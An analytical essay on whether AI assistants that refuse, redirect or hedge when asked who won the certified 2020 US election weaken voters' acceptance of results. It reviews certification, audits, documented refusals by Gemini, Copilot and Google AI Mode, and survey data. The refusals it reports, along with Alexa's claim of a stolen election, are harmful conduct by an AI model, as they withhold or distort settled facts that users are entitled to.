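# Does AI neutrality about certified election results weaken democratic legitimacy?

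## Certified results and the ways an assistant can answer

An AI assistant, meaning a general-purpose chatbot or an AI search tool that answers questions in its own words, can respond in several ways when someone asks "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?" Officially, Joe Biden won with 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232, according to the National Archives' *2020 Electoral College Results*. Trump has never conceded. Some assistants have at times avoided naming the winner. They include Google's AI Mode, a search tool that Katz (2026) tested in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, and the US government chatbot that Lotz (2026) described in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*.

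A developer may intend such an answer as neutral, but it could strengthen election denial. Election denial means believing or claiming, against the findings of courts, audits and recounts, that a certified result was false or stolen. A certified result is one that the legally responsible officials have formally declared final. If denial spreads, voters on the losing side may become less willing to accept the winner's authority.

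### The kinds of answer

Most replies to the question fall into one of these kinds. The samples are invented.

| Kind of answer | Sample |
|---|---|
| Statement | "Joe Biden won the 2020 election, defeating Donald Trump by 306 electoral votes to 232." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about elections." |
| Redirection | "For the results of the 2020 election, please see the Federal Election Commission's website." |
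| Hedge | "Biden took office in January 2021, though many people have raised questions about the count." |
| Two sides | "Democrats say Biden won fairly, while Republicans say fraud decided the outcome." |

Only the statement gives the user the fact. A refusal declines to answer the question. A redirection sends the user to another source without stating the fact. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) quotes a real redirection, in which AI Mode told users they could consult the commission's published results. A hedge discusses the claim without clearly saying whether it is true. Hedges are hard to judge because every word can be accurate, as it is in the sample, and the problem is what a reader will take the sentence to imply.

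The two-sided sample is a case of false balance: presenting two sides as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Many election questions do deserve a two-sided answer, such as whether the United States should keep the Electoral College. The Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College* (2026) presents both the complaint that the system is antiquated and undemocratic and the defence that the framers chose it to give the states a role. Counting votes can resolve a dispute over who won, but not that disagreement.

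The pattern across questions matters as well as the single reply. An assistant may decline all questions of a kind, whichever side the answer favours (blanket silence), or decline some while answering similar ones (selective silence), for instance naming the winners of 2016 and 2024 but not of 2020. Someone who asks only about 2020 cannot tell which pattern produced the reply.

### How a presidential result becomes final

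The totals that news organisations report on election night are unofficial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Results*, officials then tabulate the ballots, sometimes more than once, and carry out a canvass, in which they reconcile the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, decide which provisional ballots count, and work out what voters meant by unclear marks. Many jurisdictions also run an audit, comparing the voting system's results with a sample of the paper records, though some states do this only after certification. After the canvass, election officials certify the results in a written statement attesting that they are "a true and accurate accounting of all votes cast", in the wording of the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026).

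Local authorities certify their results first, and a state official or board then compiles the local figures and certifies the statewide result. The local authority might be a town clerk, a county board or, in Delaware, a court. In 2022, local deadlines ranged from one day after the election in New Hampshire to 30 days in West Virginia, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to Election Certification*.

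Candidates who doubt a result can ask for a recount or go to court. In many states, a very close margin, such as less than half a percentage point, triggers a recount automatically. In a recount, unlike in an audit, officials count every ballot in the race again and may change the official result, as the Election Assistance Commission's *Why do election results change after election night* explains. A court challenge, called a contest in election law, deals with how officials conducted the election.

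Presidential elections have further steps, because voters choose electors, who then choose the president. Each governor issues a "certificate of ascertainment" naming the state's electors at least six days before they meet in mid-December. Litigation over these certificates has to finish before that meeting. Campaign Legal Center's *Electing the President* (2024) lists the 2024 deadline as December 16, the day before the electors met. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win. Congress counts the votes in a joint session on January 6, and the current federal statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires Congress to treat a governor's certificate as conclusive, with one exception.

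All 50 states and the District of Columbia had certified their 2020 results by December 11 of that year, according to Ballotpedia's *Election results certification dates, 2020* (2020). When Congress met to count the electoral votes, members objected to those of Arizona and Pennsylvania, but neither chamber sustained the objections. Violence in and around the Capitol delayed the end of the count until 3:44 a.m. on January 7, 2021.

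### The declared winner and the accuracy of the count

"Who won?" can mean two different questions. The first is whom the responsible officials declared the winner. Certification itself creates this legal fact, much as a jury's verdict makes a defendant guilty in law. The second is whether the official total matches the ballots, which certification doesn't determine, just as a verdict doesn't determine whether the defendant committed the crime.

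The legal effect of an election document depends largely on the authority of whoever issues it. In 2020, people in seven states sent the federal government their own election certificates, some of them from would-be "alternate electors". The National Archives keeps copies in *2020 Presidential Election Unofficial Certificates*, but the government did not accept them as evidence of official state action. Whatever the senders believed about the vote, they had no power to appoint electors, so their certificates did not change the result. Louisiana law does give courts authority over the result, and if someone contests an election there in time, the court's final judgment determines it.

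A certifying official also cannot withhold a signature at will. An Arizona judge ordered a county board to complete a certification it had delayed and called its duty "nondiscretionary", according to the Center for American Progress' *Election Certification* (2024). One of the two supervisors responsible for the delay later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. In June 2022, a county commission in New Mexico refused to certify a primary, citing concerns about voting machines. The legal system handles such concerns separately, through audits, recounts and lawsuits.

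The empirical question is whether the reported totals matched the votes that eligible people cast. Certification is some evidence that they did, since officials sign only after a canvass, but certified totals can still be wrong. A candidate could in principle become the lawful president through an error that nobody caught.

An assistant that says "Congress certified Biden as the winner" states the legal result but not whether the count was accurate, so a reader who suspects fraud can agree and remain suspicious. "Biden won" covers both. The assistant can justify the legal claim with the certificates alone, but it needs the results of the checks on the count to justify the empirical one.

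### What the checks on the 2020 count found

*Lost, Not Stolen* (Danforth, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) examines every case that Trump and his supporters brought in the six most contested states. Its eight writers are conservatives with ties to the Republican Party, including former senators and judges, so any partisan interest they had would have favored the opposite conclusion. They found 64 cases containing 187 counts. Courts dismissed 20 cases before a hearing on the merits, the plaintiffs withdrew 14, and 30 included a hearing on the merits. Trump's side won one case, in Pennsylvania, which involved far too few votes to change the outcome. Pennsylvania was also the state where Trump alleged fraud in public but his lawyers never alleged it in court.

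Judges held hearings on the merits in 30 of the cases and dismissed 20 early, and the plaintiffs themselves ended another 14. People who believe the fraud claims sometimes object that judges disposed of the cases on technicalities and never looked at the evidence, but this fits at most the 20 early dismissals. The objection also leaves out the checks outside the courts.

Georgia's secretary of state had all five million ballots counted again by hand. This was one of three counts in the state, all of which upheld Biden's narrow victory (Groves, 2026, *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia's 2020 election*). In Arizona, the state senate commissioned a review from Cyber Ninjas, a private firm that Danforth and colleagues describe as hand-picked by the Trump side. The firm's final analysis gave Biden 99 more votes than the official count and Trump 261 fewer, in a state that Biden carried by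 10,457. Pennsylvania ran a statewide risk-limiting audit, which checks randomly chosen paper ballots until there is strong statistical evidence that the reported winner won. Wisconsin's nonpartisan audit bureau and a conservative legal group each looked for fraud widespread enough to matter and found none. Investigations by a Republican-chaired senate committee in Michigan and by Nevada's Republican secretary of state also failed to support the allegations.

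These checks test different things. A full hand count directly tests whether machines misread or switched votes, because it does not rely on the voting software. It cannot show that everyone who voted was eligible. The evidence on eligibility is less direct and comes from the canvass, officials' investigations of complaints, and the lawsuits that alleged ineligible voting. Danforth and colleagues accept that some fraud happens in almost every election year and that some of it probably goes undetected. But they saw no evidence of fraud large enough to shift the result in any state, and concluded that fraud had not changed the outcome in even one precinct.

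In January 2026 FBI agents seized hundreds of boxes of ballots and other 2020 election records from Fulton County, Georgia's most populous county. By July the bureau had assigned 260 analysts to record checks, Groves reported, and the Justice Department had released no evidence of wrongdoing. *Trump's FBI is still probing Fulton County's 2020 election results* (Mock, 2026), an article in a Democratic-aligned outlet, reported that the inquiry was still open in late November, when agents questioned the county's former elections director. A few days later a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board a digital copy of the seized records, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026).

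This investigation could still turn up something new about the count, but it has so far produced no public evidence against the earlier findings, and it has no power to undo the certification. An assistant can mention the investigation and still say that Biden won. His victory is a settled fact in the sense that the responsible institutions and the available evidence have resolved the question, even if some people still dispute it.

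### From a non-answer to weaker consent

"Legitimacy" has a moral meaning and a psychological one. In the moral sense, a government is legitimate if it has a rightful claim to govern, which in a democracy depends largely on whether it gained power under fair rules honestly applied. In the psychological sense, called perceived legitimacy, it is citizens' belief that those in office gained power rightly and that people should obey them. Surveys can measure this belief but cannot show whether a government is morally legitimate, since most of the public may believe rulers who skilfully rigged an election, and many citizens may doubt a government that won honestly.

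When Danforth and colleagues wrote in 2022 that 30 percent of the population lacked faith in election results, they were describing perception. On their own reading of the evidence, the doubt attached to a sound election. A chatbot's reply in 2026 likewise has no bearing on whether Biden came to office rightly. If it does harm, the harm comes through what people believe. (Some theories of legitimacy make the consent of the governed part of the moral standard, and on those theories a lasting loss of belief would be a moral loss too.)

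For a non-answer to weaken democratic legitimacy in the perceived sense, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Users ask about a certified result and meet a non-answer.
2. They infer something from it.
3. Their belief about the result shifts towards denial.
4. Their trust in election administration falls, meaning their confidence that officials register voters, count ballots and report results correctly.
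5. Losers' consent weakens. This is the willingness of voters and candidates on the losing side to accept the result and the winner's authority, a subject on which political scientists have survey evidence from 2020 and 2024.

The inference is the least certain of these steps. Research on election denial usually deals with elite cues, which are signals from prominent political figures or institutions that people use as a shortcut in forming their own views. A president who alleges fraud clearly signals to supporters that they should doubt the result, whereas users have to interpret an assistant's refusal for themselves. Some may conclude that the result is in doubt. Others may decide that the company fears controversy or that the software is broken, and a Biden voter might suspect the company of courting Trump. In those cases, the user may lose trust in the assistant without changing their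 view of the election. It is also unclear whether people treat an assistant as a source whose silence means anything.

Each step from a non-answer to weaker consent affects only some of the people who reached the step before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people get a non-answer, 300 read it as a sign of doubt, and 30 of those change their belief about who won. If 10 of the 30 then lose trust in election officials, and five of those become less willing to accept the result, the non-answer has affected 0.5% of the people who got it. That is a small share, but across many millions of users it would still be a lot of people. The estimate is very sensitive to how many people read a non-answer as a sign of doubt, and little is known about that.

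Distrust of election officials may also lead people to ask an assistant about the result, so a survey showing that people who met evasive answers are more likely to deny the result would prove little about whether the answers caused the denial. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, but no published one appears to have assigned people to an assistant that states, withholds or "balances" a certified result. The audits and court rulings establish what a correct belief about 2020 is, so a shift towards denial can be called an error. Researchers have to estimate how much a non-answer contributes to such a shift from evidence on the separate steps, most of which comes from studies of politicians, news reports and fact-checks.

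## Assistants that would not name the 2020 winner, in 2024 and 2026

The first step from a non-answer to weaker consent is that users ask an assistant for a certified result and don't get it. This has happened with widely used products at least twice. In 2024, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer questions about elections in any country. In late October 2026, days before the midterms, Google's AI Mode told American users who won in 2016 and 2024 but not who won in 2020.

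### Why companies grew cautious

A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023) reported that when people asked Amazon's voice assistant about fraud in the race, it said the election was "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud" and cited the video site Rumble. Two months later, in December 2023, Google announced it would restrict which election questions its chatbot, then called Bard, and its AI search summaries would answer.

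A test in January 2024 suggests that the caution had a basis. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts. They put 26 questions that voters might ask to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Teams rated the 130 answers, counting an answer as inaccurate if more than half of the team judged it so. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, reported that 51% of the answers were inaccurate and 40% harmful. About a fifth of GPT-4's answers were inaccurate, compared with more than 60% for each of Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral.

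Many of the errors were about how to vote and could keep someone from voting. Gemini answered that there was no voting precinct for postal code 19121, which covers a majority-Black neighbourhood in Philadelphia. Four of the five models gave a voter registration deadline for Nevada that fell weeks before the election, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Burke (2024) reported in *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* that Llama 2 listed text message as a way to vote in California and named a service that does not exist.

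The models did better on the 2020 result. The reviewers unanimously rated all five models' answers accurate on only one question, which came from an imagined user who feared that the 2020 election "was stolen" and wanted evidence to share with people who disagreed. Angwin and colleagues suspected that the companies had added safeguards for this conspiracy theory. Claude did less well on the allegations of fraud in Georgia, which it called "a complex political issue" without mentioning that several official reviews had upheld Biden's win there. Still, the results gave companies a much stronger reason to keep their models silent about polling places than about who won in 2020.

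The sample was small, and the testers reached the models through developer interfaces, which programmers use to build their own software. A company's public chatbot may have extra instructions and filters. A Meta spokesman called the test "meaningless" for this reason, and said that Meta's public assistant mostly sent people to election authorities when given the same questions. The objection also applies to most of the later audits. Such audits can find errors that the public product would have blocked, and can miss refusals that only the public product gives.

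### Silence about every election in 2024

In May 2024, the German newsroom Correctiv (2024) put twelve questions, some of them about the coming European elections, to Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT in German, English and Russian. Gemini would not answer even the simplest ones. In June, WIRED asked Copilot and Gemini who had won the 2020 US presidential election. Neither would confirm that Biden had beaten Trump or give the results of other American or foreign elections, according to a summary by The Decoder.

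The Washington Post tested a wider range of products that month. Digital Watch's *AI tools struggle with election questions, raising voter confusion concerns* reports that Copilot and Gemini refused to answer and pointed users to search engines. Alexa often failed to name Biden, although Amazon had said months earlier that it had fixed the problem. ChatGPT and Apple's Siri answered correctly. An American who asked the question in mid-2024 could get the right answer, a wrong or irrelevant one, or none, depending on the product.

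Google explained its rule in a statement on its preparations for the US election, saying that people depended on it for up-to-date information about candidates, voting and results, and that the new technology "can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks". It extended the restrictions from Gemini to several other products, including AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Microsoft said it planned to send some election questions to its search engine while it improved Copilot. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's rule was still in force on Election Day, when Gemini replied, "I can’t help with responses on elections and political figures right now".

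Google's reasons make sense for a count that is still under way or a polling place that has just moved, but less so for the 2020 result, which had not changed in more than three years. The most likely reason for such a broad rule is practical. A filter that blocks every election question does not have to separate settled results from open ones, and it cannot mistakenly let through a badly worded question about fraud. Users in 2024 also lost fairly little, since Gemini often gave them a link to ordinary Google Search.

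An assistant that named the 2020 winner could still mishandle claims about election fraud. Shortly before the November vote, Proof News gave five consumer products examples of debunked rumours about fake ballots, faulty machines and ineligible voters. Most of the products rejected the rumours, but ChatGPT did not, according to Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?*, although it had named Biden without difficulty in June.

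### Changes that nobody announced

Companies can change these rules at any time without telling anyone. The most detailed record of such changes in 2024 is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2025), by a team based mainly at MIT. The researchers wrote 573 questions in 22 versions each, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Republican". They put the resulting 12,606 questions to 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12.

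To detect changes across so many answers, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared each day's answer, *u*, with the model's average answer to the same question over the whole period, *v*, using a measure called cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A distance of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 1 means they have nothing in common. If a developer changes a model or its safeguards, the distance should jump on one day and stay at the new level.

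Cen and colleagues found such steps on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October step coincided with a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they found no clear cause for the two in September. The September 3 step may have come from the researchers' own set-up, because it appeared at once in several models from two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the version of the Perplexity model in the study also changed that day.

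The changes in wording were mostly slight. On September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to say how the vote would split by income. A day later, it gave almost the same reply but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic. A user would hardly notice the change, but it shows that a model can go from refusing a question to partly answering it within a day.

The study also roughly measured refusals. The researchers asked models which candidate was the most "ethical", "popular", "weak" and so on, and had another model score how closely each reply matched "Trump", "Harris", "Biden", "Other" or "Unsure". They treated the share of the score that went to "Other" and "Unsure" as the refusal rate, which exceeded 40% for every trait. GPT-4 and two of the Claude models had the highest rates, and Perplexity's model had by far the lowest. This measure overstates refusals somewhat, because a reply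 that named a fourth politician would also count. More importantly, there is no certified answer to who is most ethical, so declining to answer is a reasonable form of neutrality. The finding shows that models often abstained on political questions in 2024, but not how often they withheld a certified result.

All the models in the study also changed their replies somewhat when users described themselves, and GPT-4o reacted more to a stated party than to the other identities. If the same happens with questions about 2020, Republicans and Democrats could get differently worded answers from the same assistant, and auditors who ask each question once, without personal details, would miss the difference.

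### AI Mode in October 2026

By September 2026 Google was promoting its AI products as a source of election information. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) promised official voting data and live Associated Press results in AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app. The products had behaved inconsistently earlier that year. CyberScoop reported that in February, between two rounds of a study of election questions, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for people who searched in a private browser window and gave them only links.

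Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, reconstructed how the October incident began. At 11:31 p.m. Eastern time on October 27, a Bluesky user posted a screenshot in which Google's AI declined to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was up for re-election. (Her next race is in 2028.) Minutes later, the same user posted a screenshot in which the AI declined to say who had won the 2020 presidential election.

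On Wednesday several people repeated the experiment. Bickerton reported that the writer Charles C. Mann asked AI Mode about the 2020 and 2024 elections roughly a minute apart, in questions "identical except for a single digit". For 2024 it named Trump and cited CNN, but for 2020 it referred Mann to "official voter portals and certified documents". Molloy found a similar difference with yes-or-no questions. AI Mode would confirm that Trump won in 2016 and that Hillary Clinton did not, but when asked whether Biden had won in 2020, or whether Trump had, it told the user to look the answer up.

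The answer depended on the product and on the user's apparent location. In tests by Katz, the Gemini app named Biden and gave the correct electoral and popular vote totals. Ars Technica used VPNs, which make a computer appear to be in another country, to reach AI Mode from Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada, and got direct answers each time. Sarah Fielding of Fast Company, who was in the United Kingdom, also got an answer naming Biden until she set her VPN to the United States. Both results come from Molloy's account.

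Google's news account conceded on Bluesky shortly after 1 p.m. that the reply "isn’t the most helpful response on Search". The company later said that AI Mode checks answers about recent elections against news articles or AP data and answers about older ones against historical records, and that there was a "technical gap" for 2020. The 2022 Senate races had the same problem. By 6:35 p.m. AI Mode was naming Biden again when Molloy tried it, and at 11:30 the next morning Newsweek got equivalent answers for 2020 and 2024. The repair came within about 19 hours of the first screenshot, but the fault may have begun much earlier, and Google has not said how many people asked the question while it lasted.

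Some evidence supports Google's account. Murkowski last ran in 2022, one of the affected years, and the screenshot about the senator's next race was public before Google had explained anything. The 2020 and 2022 elections could also have fallen between the two sets of records, because 2016 is old enough to count as history and 2024 is clearly recent. Molloy guesses that the checking step failed and that AI Mode then fell back on telling users to look for themselves. If Google had only wanted to please Trump, it would have had little reason to block the 2022 Senate races too.

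The explanation does not cover the difference between countries. Perhaps the check ran only for users in the United States and people elsewhere got the model's unchecked answer, but Google has not said so. The speed of the repair doesn't show whether the refusal was deliberate, because a company would withdraw an embarrassing block as fast as it would correct a bug. Nobody outside Google can inspect the rules that produced the reply or find out who wrote them, and the company did not answer Molloy's questions. Before the repair, testers could have learned more by asking about obscure races from 2020, such as safe Senate seats. If AI Mode had named those winners but not Biden, an accident would have looked much less likely.

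On this evidence an accident is more probable than a political decision, though not by enough to rule the decision out.

### Why selective silence looks partisan

Someone who suspected in 2024 that Gemini was protecting Trump could have tested this by asking it about the 2016 election or a foreign one. Gemini would have refused those questions too, so the test would not have supported the suspicion. In 2026, the same test made AI Mode look more biased.

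Users can learn something from a non-answer only if it is more likely in some circumstances than in others. If an assistant refuses all election questions, users cannot infer from its silence whether a result is sound or doubtful. Once it has named the winners of 2016 and 2024, they can rule out both a general rule against election questions and a lack of access to results. The most obvious remaining difference is that Trump disputes the 2020 result. A boundary between two databases would explain the pattern equally well, but users cannot see the databases.

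Events had also given people reasons to assume the worst. Lotz reported that the US government's own chatbot had refused to answer some users on the same subject a month earlier. Google had adopted Trump's new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario on its American maps, explaining that it follows the federal place-name database. It had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and its subsidiary YouTube had paid $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit he had brought. At a rally that October, Trump boasted crudely of Google's new deference.

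Many observers saw Gemini's refusal to name the 2020 winner as deliberate or political. Daniel Pearson, an editorial writer at the Philadelphia Inquirer, asked whether Gemini was trying to win a Republican primary. Zeke Hausfather, a San Francisco-based writer, stated as fact that Google had "specifically prevented" the tool from naming the winner. Mediaite, a media news site, opened its story by asking whether the chatbot wanted a job in the Trump administration.

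All three observers inferred something about Google, and none came to doubt that Biden had won. This is some evidence for the second step in the chain, that people infer things from a non-answer, but the inference was not the one that would feed election denial. The observers are also a poor sample, because people who post such a screenshot in protest already know the result, and someone who took the silence as a sign that the count was in doubt would have had no reason to complain to Google. Experiments on how people interpret missing labels and two-sided news reports are a better guide to what less informed users made of the non-answer.

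### How often assistants hedge on false claims

The two episodes became news because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often users ordinarily get non-answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research organisation, collected more systematic evidence in June 2026. It tested the free versions of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote five leading questions with false or misleading premises, on subjects such as noncitizen voting, voting machines and drop boxes. Each model received these 50 questions in both English and Spanish.

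de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, sorted the answers into nine categories. Four are kinds of refutation, which differ in whether the answer also directs the user to a reliable source and whether it acknowledges the values behind the question, such as a wish for secure elections. Three are kinds of agreement with the false claim, the worst of which encourages the user to act on it. One is for answers that decline to engage. The remaining category, "ambiguous", is for answers that take no clear position on the central claim, which makes them hedges.

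In English, 91% of the 300 answers refuted the claim, four agreed with it, and about two dozen hedged or declined. Most of those two dozen came from Muse Spark, which gave 11 ambiguous answers out of 50 (22%), and Gemini, which gave 9 out of 50 (18%). None of the other four models hedged more than 4% of the time. The Spanish results were similar, with 89% of answers refuting the claim and ambiguous answers making up 18% of Gemini's and 16% of Muse Spark's.

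An AI model sorted the answers. Human analysts checked 5% of its decisions and judged between 92% and 100% of them correct. That is accurate enough to support the overall figure, but the counts for single models are so small that two or three mistakes would change them noticeably. The two-answer difference between Muse Spark and Gemini is therefore too small to be meaningful. The researchers also asked each model each question only once, and a model can answer the same question differently on another try.

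The ISD questions were about alleged weaknesses in how states run elections, so Gemini's 18% does not measure how often it withholds certified results. All six models did better on specific allegations of past fraud than on vaguer subjects such as ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots. Five of the six failed, in at least one language, to refute the allegation in a question about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the difference to the large number of news stories and fact-checks about past fraud claims, which the models draw on. If they are right, models should hedge about who won in 2020 less often than these percentages suggest, because few election claims have received more coverage.

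Assistants may do worse in everyday use, because the test questions concerned well-known controversies. The researchers call the findings "an encouraging best-case scenario". A new rumour about one county's count would have fewer fact-checks available. Real users also argue back over several messages, which could make an assistant more likely to accept a false claim. On the other hand, the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, where models are most likely to go wrong.

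The researchers tested five of the six models through developer interfaces and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. Such audits are useful for measuring how a model handles false claims, but they can miss a refusal that a company adds later, on purpose or by accident. The AI Mode failure, for example, occurred in one Google product in one country while the Gemini app worked normally, and a test of the underlying model would probably have found nothing wrong.

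An average over six models also gives DeepSeek the same weight as Google. If more Americans use Google's and Meta's assistants than the others, the typical user will get hedged answers more often than the average rate.

De la Fuente and colleagues note that other researchers' results agree with ISD's general finding, and link to a Brennan Center report on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. Models have apparently also become more reliable on the practical questions that worried companies in 2024. ISD judged 71% of English answers to ordinary voter questions accurate and complete, and 12% outdated or wrong. The 2024 test used different questions and standards, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. But States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, also found that accuracy was improving, though answers remained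 incomplete and inconsistent. Models still make serious errors, and Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

### How many people ask

Few American voters knowingly use chatbots for information about politics and elections, though de la Fuente and colleagues expect the share to grow. Roughly a quarter of adults use chatbots every day for some purpose, according to figures in the ISD report, and about 10% say they get news from them.

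AI search reaches many more people than chatbots do. About 60% of Americans say they read the AI-written summaries that search engines produce, six times as many as get news from chatbots. AI Mode is closer to those summaries than to a separate chatbot because, as Molloy notes, it opens by default when someone searches on Google. A person who typed "who won the 2020 election" into Google on October 28 may not have thought of it as using AI. In 2024, Gemini could send people to Google Search for the answer. In 2026, the search itself did not answer, and people had to go on to a government website to find the winner.

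These figures describe use in general, and no one has published counts of how many people ask an assistant about a certified result or how many get no answer. Reasonable guesses about the first step in the chain therefore vary widely. In a normal week, most people who ask a leading assistant who won in 2020 probably get Biden's name. During a fault like the one in October 2026, nearly every American who asks the affected product might not get his name. Such a fault can occur in the week before an election, when more people than usual are likely to ask.

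## Whether losing voters accepted the US results of 2020 and 2024

A non-answer that makes someone doubt a certified result weakens democratic legitimacy only if the doubt also affects the last two steps of the chain, which are trust in election administration and losers' consent. The US presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 are good cases for studying those steps because Trump ran in both, losing the first and winning the second.

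### Why democracy depends on losing voters

Voters whose candidate wins have an easy reason to support the electoral system, but losing voters have to accept it as legitimate despite a result they did not want. Nadeau and Blais (1993), in *Accepting the Election Outcome*, called this acceptance "losers' consent" and argued that electoral democracy depends on keeping the support of a substantial share of losing voters. In a close race, the losers make up nearly half the voters, so a government without their consent would have to rely much more on force.

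Researchers usually measure the gap between voters on the winning and losing sides by asking how satisfied they are with democracy or how much they trust its institutions. Anderson, Blais and colleagues (2005), in *Losers’ Consent*, treat the gap as a persistent feature of democratic politics. They compared 18 older democracies with 15 post-communist countries, according to the research institute PRIO, and argue that losers' incentives to accept defeat depend on who the losers are and on the political setting. Moehler (2005), in *Free and fair or fraudulent and forged*, analysed interviews with more than 20,000 people in 12 African countries and also found losers less inclined than winners to trust institutions and consent to the government's authority.

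Satisfaction with democracy is an imperfect measure of consent, since a dissatisfied loser may still obey the law and wait for the next election. The average for losers can also combine two very different groups. An analysis on LSE Blogs found that 52% of winners and 45% of losers were satisfied with democracy after the Brexit referendum. Among the losers, 57% of "graceful" ones, who accepted the result, were satisfied, compared with 37% of "sore" ones.

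Encouraging people to lose gracefully may narrow the gap between winners and losers. In an experiment reported in the appendix *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, people whose side lost a decision rated it 0.93 points less fair than the winners did, and a generic "good loser" message raised the losers' ratings by about the same amount.

### The winner effect in 2020 and 2024

Voters usually become more confident in an election after their candidate wins and less confident after their candidate loses. This winner effect appeared in both 2020 and 2024, but losing voters' confidence fell far more in 2020.

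The table compares survey answers after the 2020 and 2024 elections. *How We Voted in 2024* (Stewart, 2025) reports on a survey of 10,200 registered voters, and *Voters Broadly Positive About How Elections Were Conducted* (Pew Research Center, 2024) covers about 8,000 people who voted. Pew's figures are for people who voted for Trump or his Democratic opponent.

| Confident in the count of | Republicans, 2020 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2020 | Democrats, 2024 |
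|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes nationwide (Stewart) | 22% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Votes in their own state (Stewart) | 63% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| In-person votes (Pew Research Center) | 64% | 94% | 98% | 86% |
| Mail ballots (Pew Research Center) | 19% | 72% | 95% | 78% |

Republicans had been more trusting before the election. In April 2020, 75% of them expected it to be fair and accurate, compared with 46% of Democrats (Daniller, 2026, *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?*). Pollsters worded the questions differently before and after the election, but that alone could hardly explain a drop of about 50 points among Republicans.

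Republicans' trust in the vote rose after the 2024 election, while Democrats' fell. The share of Republicans highly confident in the national count rose from about two in ten in October to six in ten in December, while the share of Democrats fell from about seven in ten to six in ten, according to AP-NORC polls reported in PBS News' *Republicans’ trust in U.S. elections jumps after Trump’s win, AP-NORC poll finds* (2025). Morning Consult's *Trust in elections increased in 2024, especially among Republicans* found larger changes in the belief that the election was "free and fair", which rose from 47% to 92% among Republicans and fell from 86% to 69% among Democrats.

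These polls questioned different people each time, so a panel of 6,175 adults interviewed repeatedly from 2020 to 2024 is a better measure. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025) reports that the share of Trump supporters who agreed that American elections are fair rose from 28% to 55% after Trump's victory, while the share of Harris supporters fell 8 points from 82%. Even after winning, only 11% of Trump supporters agreed strongly. The panel question was about American elections in general, which probably explains why 55% is so far below Morning Consult's 92%. Winning convinced nearly all Republicans that the 2024 election was sound, but many still distrusted the system. In Pew's survey, 55% of Trump voters had little or no confidence that officials had kept ineligible people from voting.

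Trump's supporters lost much more confidence after he refused to concede in 2020 than Harris's did after she conceded the day after the 2024 election. But comparing the two elections doesn't isolate the effect of conceding, because the losers also belonged to different parties and the share of voters using mail ballots fell from 43% in 2020 to 29% in 2024. Mail ballots and slow counts during a pandemic might have raised suspicion whatever Trump did.

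Two details in the table suggest that Trump's claims still mattered. He had attacked mail voting in particular, and his voters trusted the count of in-person ballots far more than that of mail ballots. Republicans were also nearly three times as likely to trust their own state's count as the national one. If bad experiences at the polls had caused the distrust, it should have been strongest in voters' own states. Instead, the doubts were mostly about other states, whose elections voters learn about through politicians and the media. Experiments that randomly assign people to read fraud claims can test the effect of such claims more directly.

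The winner effect is also large compared with the effect of AI messages. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, questioned registered voters just before and just after the 2024 election. Learning the outcome moved Republicans' confidence, relative to other voters', by roughly one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The study's AI-written messages had raised confidence by 0.16 points before the election. A single non-answer, which contains no argument, is unlikely to affect confidence nearly as much as an election result does.

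### The 2026 midterms

Daniller reports that, with Trump back in office, 58% of Democrats expected the midterms to be fair and accurate, down from 77% before the 2024 election, while the share of Republicans who expected this rose from 47% to 55%. Confidence seems to depend partly on who is in the White House. Still, in late October, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026) reported that two-thirds of Republicans thought there would be enough fraud to decide control of Congress.

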